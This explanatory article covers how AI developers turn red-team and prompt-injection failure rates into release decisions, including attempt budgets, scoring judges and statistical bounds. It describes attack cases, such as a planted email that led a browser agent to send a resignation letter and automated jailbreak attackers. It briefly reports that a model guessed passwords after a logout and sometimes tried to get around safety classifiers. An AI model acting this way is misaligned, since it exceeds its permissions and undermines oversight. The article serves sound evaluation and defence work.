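# How measured adversarial failure rates are used to decide whether to release an AI model behaviour

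## The decision and the numbers behind it

AI developers usually attack a new model behaviour in tests before they release it. A *model behaviour* is something a model does for its users or has permission to do, such as browsing the web, running commands on a computer or answering questions about chemistry. It becomes a feature when a company offers it as part of a product. In an *adversarial evaluation*, people or programs try to make the model fail, for instance by planting hostile text on a web page the model will visit. The testers then count how often they succeed. The count is seldom zero, so someone has to decide whether the behaviour is good enough to release, to whom, and with what warning.

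The agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser can read a user's email and browse the web. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on this agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated the text inside it as a command, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

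That attack took place in a test, but criminals are trying the same thing. Mascellino (October 2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were written to fool both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

Suppose testers run a thousand such attacks on the assistant and ten work. If the company released the assistant, most users would never encounter an attack and would save a good deal of time, but a few might have their tax documents forwarded to a stranger. The company has to decide whether the benefit justifies that risk.

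### Attacks, rates and safeguards

The resignation email was a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in content that a model reads and meant to turn the model against its user. A *jailbreak* is an input by which users themselves get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as helping with a cyberattack. Because the user is the attacker only in a jailbreak, a defence against one may do little against the other. One jailbreak technique that worked on Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, prompted US export controls. When the model came back in July 2026, it had a new classifier, a program that screens text for signs of danger. The classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

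A model's *failure rate* is the share of trials in which it did what it should not, whether or not the test involved an attacker. When there is an attacker, the *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that work, and the *pass rate* is the remainder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 worked, which gives an attack success rate of about 3.2% and a pass rate of about 96.8%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

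*Safeguards* are protections a developer puts around a model, separate from the model's own training. Examples are the Fable 5 classifier and a request for confirmation before an agent sends an email. Developers report their results in a *system card*, a document released with a model that describes its safety tests. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long.

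### Three questions that people confuse

Those 190 pages contain answers to at least three separate questions: whether the model can do something dangerous, whether its protections withstand attacks, and whether it behaves well when nobody is provoking it.

Capability tests deliberately remove protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. Testers used a "helpful-only" version, which had received less of the training that teaches a model to refuse. It reached median scores of 23.5 out of 32 in a voter suppression scenario and 26 in one about stirring up domestic divisions. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a lot of human direction. The fully trained model refused the same tasks. Readers need both results to see that the model has some of the skills for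 such a campaign and that the released version refused to use them.

Tests of safeguards involve an attacker who tries, for example, to hijack a model, as in the competition, or to jailbreak it. These tests can cover the model's trained resistance alone or the model together with the protections around it, and the two approaches can give very different results.

Tests of *propensity* measure what a model tends to do when no attacker provokes it. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, after an accidental logout, an early version guessed passwords to try to finish its task.

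A new model can be more dangerous in the wrong hands than its predecessor, yet harder to misuse and better behaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also found Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

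A finding that a model has a dangerous capability determines how strong its protections must be, but does not by itself settle whether to release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published by December 2025. It lists capability thresholds in nine of them and protections at deployment in all twelve. Usually, if a model crosses a threshold, the company must have adequate protections in place before releasing it. An attack success rate is evidence about those protections, but it is poor evidence about what the model could do without them or how it behaves in ordinary use.

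### Why a perfect pass is rare

A test can only sample the inputs that a model might face, because a model that reads email and web pages accepts almost any text or image, and attackers can choose inputs to make it fail. In writing about its browser extension, Anthropic said that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry hostile instructions. OpenAI calls the attack surface "effectively unbounded".

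The attacker also chooses the inputs. Ordinary users come across a model's weak spots more or less by chance in the course of their work, while an attacker searches for one and then uses it repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours in their competition and on several families of models. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. This model could try an idea on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the idea before committing to it. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI could then train against them.

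OpenAI drew a blunt conclusion in December 2025. Prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Seven months later, Anthropic reported results from testing Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each by professional attackers. With the model reasoning before it acted and no safeguards around it, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. None succeeded with auto mode on, which adds one safeguard that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compared this result with OpenAI's remark and added that the zero holds only with auto mode on.

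The two companies were making different kinds of claim. Anthropic found no failures in 129 scenarios on one *surface*, the setting in which attackers meet the model. The same model still failed on other surfaces. With scanning of incoming content switched on, attackers who had 200 tries at each scenario succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 1 of 14 where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. OpenAI was making a forecast about attacks that nobody has invented yet, which zero failures on a fixed set of scenarios cannot refute. The result does count against reading OpenAI's remark to mean that defence is hopeless, because skilled people had ten tries per scenario at a widely feared kind of attack and never succeeded.

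The raw failure rates also give no reason to expect a stronger model to be safer. In the same browser test without safeguards, the highly capable Claude Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93%.

Perfect scores are easier to get on old tests. Anthropic has stopped reporting one well-known prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the top for several releases, and it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

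### The cost to honest users

A company could make its model's failure rate very low by having the model refuse nearly everything. For example, a browser agent that never clicks on anything is hard to hijack. But nobody would use such an agent, which limits how much a developer can lower the failure rate this way.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a classifier. It typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks any request that scores above a cut-off set by the developer. Lowering the cut-off reduces the *false-negative rate*, the share of dangerous requests that the system allows, but raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks, so even a small false-positive rate can mean many blocked requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 99%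 of attacks but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 harmless requests, about ten for every attack it blocks.

Training the model itself involves a similar choice. In its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times, with no extra safeguards.

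| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |

The differences among the lower three rows are too small to mean much, but Sonnet 5's results differ more. Over 610 trials of each kind, it refused about 20 more malicious requests than Opus 5 did, but failed on about 50 more legitimate ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single successful malicious request would do, which the table doesn't show.

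Developers can sometimes make a model safer and reduce needless refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Developers can also make a rule more precise. Opus 5's safeguards let users hunt for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same hunt in compiled programs, which is more often a step in an attack. But with any given model and classifier, the developer still has to choose a balance between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Anthropic chose caution for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, giving the model's capabilities as the reason. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company works on reducing false positives.

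### What a company can decide, and who decides it

With the rates in hand, a company has roughly four options:

- It can release the behaviour to everyone, usually with safeguards switched on. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.
- It can release with limits on who gets access or on what the model may do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it.
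- It can release a labelled preview, as Anthropic first did with its Chrome extension, so that users know they are trying something unfinished.
- It can delay the release or refuse it. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set out conditions for halting a deployment.

A company can make different release decisions about the same model, as with Fable and Mythos, because each decision covers a behaviour for a particular group of users, behind particular safeguards. The decision can also come well before any public release. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block models like Astra even from internal use.

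Some safeguards depend on the user. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask for confirmation before certain consequential steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email. It also advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need and to avoid broad instructions, such as to deal with their whole inbox. This advice leaves users to manage part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the safeguards and that the company accepts when it releases the feature.

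Usually, a safety team runs the tests, a senior group reviews them and an executive signs off. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision jointly to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

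These procedures exist mainly for catastrophic dangers. The threats METR found in the policies include biological weapons, cyberattacks and runaway automation of AI research, but not prompt injection. An email assistant that fails against one attack in a hundred may therefore never reach the senior group as a severe risk, and the decision presumably falls to the people who review any product launch. Written release criteria for such cases are harder to find.

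### History: from model cards to system cards

The practice of publishing test results at release began with a concern about fairness more than about attackers. In 2019 *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document on its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. In 2022 OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which also covered the filters and access rules around the model. When it published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. This relative figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 still responded. The 2026 card for Opus 5 gives absolute failure rates for coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards,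 counted both by attempt and by scenario. For the coding attacks with scanning switched on, the failure rate is 0.18% by attempt and 10% by scenario.

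## What an attack success rate counts

In February 2026 Anthropic published very different results from two prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Both tests used a version of Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. When the model was writing code, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each scenario. When the model was operating a computer's graphical interface by clicking and typing, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

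| Surface | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

An attack success rate describes a whole test, including the model, the product around it, the attack surface, the attacker's skill and knowledge, the number of attempts, and the rules for counting trials and successes. If testers keep the same model but change any of the other conditions, the rate can change a lot, so Opus 4.6 has no single attack success rate.

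The product's settings are the easiest of these to overlook. The figures in the table are for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. With that setting off, the graphical interface rates rise to 20.0% and 85.7%. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, extended thinking raised the success rate for attackers with 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, and Anthropic could not explain why.

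Some published rates describe a configuration that no customer can use. Anthropic ran its browser test of Opus 5 in a product called Claude Cowork and measured a 3.70% failure rate for the model without safeguards. But for customers, Cowork always scans incoming content for injections. The 3.70% is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't measure how exposed Cowork users are.

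The surface most vulnerable to attack also varies by model. Across all the models in the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks worked most often on agents that used tools such as shopping or banking functions (4.82%), less often on graphical interfaces (3.13%) and least often on coding agents (2.51%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, attacks worked far more often on graphical interfaces (16.2%) than on the other two surfaces.

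### The attacker's skill and knowledge

Gray Swan's older attacker for the graphical interface test never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on, so Anthropic asked for a stronger one. Anthropic then reported results from both attackers against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off. With 200 attempts, the older attacker succeeded in 7.14% of scenarios and the newer one in 85.7%, so Opus 4.6 would have looked far more resistant if Anthropic had used only the older one. Those percentages correspond to 1 and 12 of 14 scenarios, the total Anthropic gives for this test in its later card for Opus 5.

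The browser results changed even more. In February, attackers had ten tries at each of 389 browser scenarios and succeeded in 2.06% of them against Opus 4.6 without safeguards. In April, the same model failed 80.41% of the time in a newer browser test, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A decision to approve a browser agent because of the 2% figure would have depended heavily on which test was used.

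Attackers also differ in what they know. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action the agent had to take. Real attackers seldom have either piece of information. The organisers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks limited to one turn. This is reasonable given how much participants knew, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could still exceed the bound. Anthropic similarly cautions that rates in real use would probably be lower than its graphical interface figures, because its scenarios are simplified, the model always encounters the hidden instruction, and the attacker has practised against Claude.

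An attacker trained against one company's models may miss weaknesses in another's, which can also distort comparisons between them. The AI company Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam with an attacker that had trained against Claude models, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about comparing the results across models.

A test can also start from attacks that have already worked. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against every model. Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the competition. The worst result was 53%, for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, whereas no model had exceeded 8.5% in the competition. The rates rose because the testers had left out the attacks that never worked on any model, which made up most of the original attempts. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer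 last.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The *attempt budget* is the number of tries an attacker gets before the testers score the result. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

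1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

The formula doesn't fit the Opus 4.6 figures. If p is 17.8% and k is 200, the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a quadrillion, so Shade should have broken every scenario. It broke 11 out of 14, or 78.6%. The three unbroken scenarios are even harder to explain with the formula because Shade is an *adaptive attacker*, one that changes its attack after seeing how the system responds, so its later attempts should have been better than its first.

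The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. The 17.8% is an average, and it may combine scenarios in which half the attempts work with others in which hardly any do. Shade may also have kept trying ideas similar to ones that had already failed. In both cases, the successes would cluster in some scenarios.

An average success rate doesn't show whether successes are clustered in a few scenarios. In a test with ten scenarios, 1% of attempts might succeed overall. If every scenario has a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each can expect to break about six. If one scenario has a rate of 10% and the other nine are unbreakable, the attacker will almost certainly break that one. In the first case the developer has a general weakness to deal with, while in the second the developer could fix one problem, or withhold one kind of task, and release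 everything else.

Opus 5 looks much more like the second system. In its graphical interface test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%, while all 2,600 attempts at the other 13 failed. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, the attacker would have broken about nine of them. People whose work resembles the weak scenario face a much higher risk than the average implies. Most others presumably face a lower one, although 200 failed attempts don't prove that a scenario is unbreakable.

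The formula's predictions tend to get worse as the number of attempts grows. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close, but 99% after a hundred. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so the later attempts are made on the hard ones. A developer who wants to know how often a patient attacker would succeed therefore has to run the long test rather than extrapolate from the short one.

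### What counts as one trial

The *trial unit* is whatever the testers count as one trial: a response, a prompt, a scenario or a whole attack campaign. Suppose a developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and flagged a prompt if at least one response was bad. It reported only that it had flagged 4 of the 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Those 4 prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 bad responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Readers could not calculate the exact rate from the published count. The rate per response is relevant to someone who asks a question once, but the rate per prompt is closer to what matters for someone who asks five times and keeps the worst answer.

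The competition's success rates also depend on the unit counted. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Submitted attacks are a third possible unit, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks.

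Testers also have to decide which trials to leave out. In the February browser test, Anthropic counted only the hidden instructions that the model saw, because a model that never opened the hostile page had not resisted anything. That makes sense for measuring resistance, but the risk to a user also depends on how often the agent opens such pages.

The right unit depends on which attacker the developer is worried about. A criminal who sends the same email to a million inboxes gets one try at each, so the success rate per attempt is a reasonable measure. Someone who wants the contents of one executive's mailbox can keep sending emails, so the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds is a better measure.

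### What counts as a success

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action in about a quarter of the cases where it took one, so its 0.5% rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. A bank that wants to know how often money would leave the account should use the 16% and 2% figures.

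Two reasonable judges can disagree even when they are looking for the same thing. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran prompt injections against a range of models, an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent. A rule-based check put the figure at 15.4%.

Changing a benchmark's rules can also change a model's measured rate. The 63% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts came from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. A few months later, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% for the same model on the same benchmark, again after a hundred attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had dropped the attacks in which the user is the attacker. Someone who compared the old 63% for Opus 4.5 with the new 14.8% for Opus 4.6 would have seen a large improvement, but under the new rules the two models' rates differed by only 1.7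 percentage points.

### When two rates can be compared

Microsoft researchers have worked out when such comparisons are legitimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of how patients in general would fare. They set two conditions for comparing two rates:

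- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying quantities must themselves be worth comparing. Nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.
- **Measurement validity:** each test must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to measure.

One study compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, a model from Meta, and reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. But the researchers gave the first method 392 responses to each harmful question and picked the most promising, while the second method got one. Even if each response independently had only a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of at least one harmful response in 392. The difference between the two rates may be due more to the number of tries than to the methods.

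Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repeated sampling alone could produce harmful responses. They put 160 questions from another study to a smaller version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the questions, at least one response was judged harmful. The best specialised jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

Similar rates can also measure different kinds of attack. In an article about the Opus 4.6 results, VentureBeat also cited a rate of 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That is close to the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, but it came from a test of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, whereas the Opus 4.6 rate was for prompt injection.

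A measurement can be invalid because of the questions or the judge. Many of the 160 supposedly harmful questions were innocuous, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten were meant to elicit answers that broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. When a model answers innocuous questions, its helpful answers are counted as failures and raise its failure rate.

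The problem with judges is less obvious. If a system's true failure rate is α, the rate that a judge will report on average is:

(share of real failures the judge catches × α) + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

The paper gives an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported failure rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses. The second system looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so the researchers want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system.

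*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis doesn't measure how large the gap in the evidence is. The objection is fair, since almost any comparison will violate the conditions a little. Readers need to know whether a particular flaw would shift the result in the right direction, and by enough to account for it.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of models using 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Gray Swan had collected the attacks from a new round of its competition, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic reported that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic concluded that an attack on Sol was ten times as likely to succeed as one on Opus 5.

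The test meets much of the first condition. All the models faced the same pool of attacks with the same attempt budget, and all used extended thinking. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. Extra safeguards would have lowered the other models' attack success rates, so this difference cannot explain why Claude's were lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been a target in the competition that produced the attacks, and people had tuned some of the attacks to it. Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is therefore not directly comparable.

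Replaying attacks also measures only how well a fixed collection of attacks carries over to each model, so the result depends heavily on where the collection came from. In the first competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The gap could be smaller if the collection included more attacks developed against Claude, or if an attacker studied Opus 5 and adapted to it.

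As for the second condition, Anthropic doesn't report scoring error rates for each model alongside the comparison. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5, so a judge that wrongly flagged about 3% of Sol's safe responses and none of Opus 5's could produce the whole difference. That seems unlikely if the scoring resembled the first competition's, where a program checked the agent's actions in 39 of 41 scenarios, but testers should still rule out such errors.

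The comparison is decent evidence that Opus 5 resisted these attacks better than Sol did. The "ten times" figure deserves less weight, because the ratio is about 15 on a single attempt and unknown after 200 attempts by an attacker who adapts. The comparison also doesn't show which company's product is safer, because customers use Claude with safeguards that Anthropic left out of the test.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

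Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only one successful attempt, so the failed ones are only a nuisance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show a large improvement in the model's own resistance, but they don't measure how long a determined expert would need to get reliable help from the finished product, with its monitoring and other safeguards in place.

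The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the effort an attack takes more directly, by recording how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*. This is a general way around a model's safety rules, rather than a trick that works for one question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

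Xander Davies, who leads the team that carries out these attacks, reported in a talk the same month that the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in half a year (Davies 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). The time also varied by subject, from about five hours to get help with biological misuse to ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. Developers put the most work into protecting against the worst dangers, so a long time for biology is weak evidence of how well a model is protected elsewhere.

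The 2026 figures are still given in hours. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The latest result is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, released that summer. According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch and developed some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

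The similar figures of seven hours in 2025 and six hours in May don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. They cover different models and different kinds of misuse, and the attackers had months of extra practice by May. An effort measure depends on its set-up just as a success rate does, and it usually rests on far fewer trials, because experts' time is expensive. It also measures only the effort needed for the first break. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, they can share it, and the next person may need only minutes.

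Effort can also be measured in money, which makes it easier to hold the attacker constant. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The choice of attacker is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, since all four models faced the same test. But Sol's result shows only that it withstood the effort FAR.AI put in. AISI had defeated the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol, in every round before launch. OpenAI's fixes may account for some of the difference, and AISI's experts may have been more skilled or had more time.

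## What few or no failures prove

If testers give a model 520 hostile prompts and it never fails, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

### The rule of three

As with repeated attacks, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true failure rate. To find out how high the true rate could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

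(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After zero failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero failures in 520 trials give an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The bound falls to 0.42% with zero failures in 720 trials and 0.14% with zero in 2,100.

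The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what evaluators knew about the model before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, because drug trials often end without a single case of a feared side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect companies to use the rule in that situation, which can give a side effect that nobody saw in the trials a higher official frequency than its true one. An AI model's failure rate can be overstated in the same way, since zero failures in 50 trials give a bound of about 6% however safe the model is. The test rules out rates above the bound, but the bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate.

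Error bars are usually calculated from a formula for the standard error of a rate, which gives exactly zero when there are no failures. After 50 trials without a failure, that would wrongly imply that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

A test with a few failures is still useful, but its upper bound is higher. With one failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2 flagged 4 of 328 prompts. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the true rate per prompt could be anywhere from 0.33% to 3.09%.

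### How much a clean result should change a belief

A company deciding on a release also wants to know how much a clean result should change its mind. Kaur works this out by comparing the possibility that the model is unsafe, with failure rate p_u, to the possibility that it is acceptable, with a lower rate p_s. In her main examples, p_s is half of p_u.

An unsafe model gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p_u)^n, and an acceptable model does so with probability (1 − p_s)^n. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the unsafe model's probability divided by the acceptable model's:

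[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

If a model completes 520 trials without a failure, and a failure rate of 1% counts as unsafe, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is about 0.07. Someone who began by thinking the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. If it is 0.01%, the chance stays close to 50%.

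If the company wants a ratio of τ or lower, it can solve for the number of trials it needs:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

Kaur tabulates the results for four unsafe rates. She includes a simpler standard, *false certification*, which is the chance that a model with the unsafe rate p_u passes with no failures in n trials. That chance is (1 − p_u)^n, so it doesn't depend on the acceptable rate.

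| What a clean result should achieve | Trials needed if the unsafe rate is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the unsafe rate requires about ten times as many trials, and at some point nobody can afford them. If N is the largest number of trials a company can run and r is p_s divided by p_u, a clean result can reach the standard τ only when the unsafe rate is above roughly:

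−ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur proves that a large enough test is always feasible above this boundary and never feasible below it. With a limit of 100,000 trials, even halving the odds is impossible when the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. For dangers that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

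When a dangerous failure is too rare for a test to detect, developers can count failures more strictly. A judge that also flags borderline answers will record more failures, and the higher rate is easier to detect. But the result then covers a milder kind of failure, so the developer still has to argue that a model that avoids the mild kind also avoids the severe one.

The same calculation shows that a single failure can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If the unsafe rate is 1%, an unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one between two and three times. One failure is therefore more likely from an acceptable model, and it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about sevenfold. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failure in 520 trials instead multiplies those odds by 1.54. This reasoning suits behaviours where a company can tolerate an occasional failure.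 When the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproducible failure proves that it can, and trials without failures are only weak evidence that it can't.

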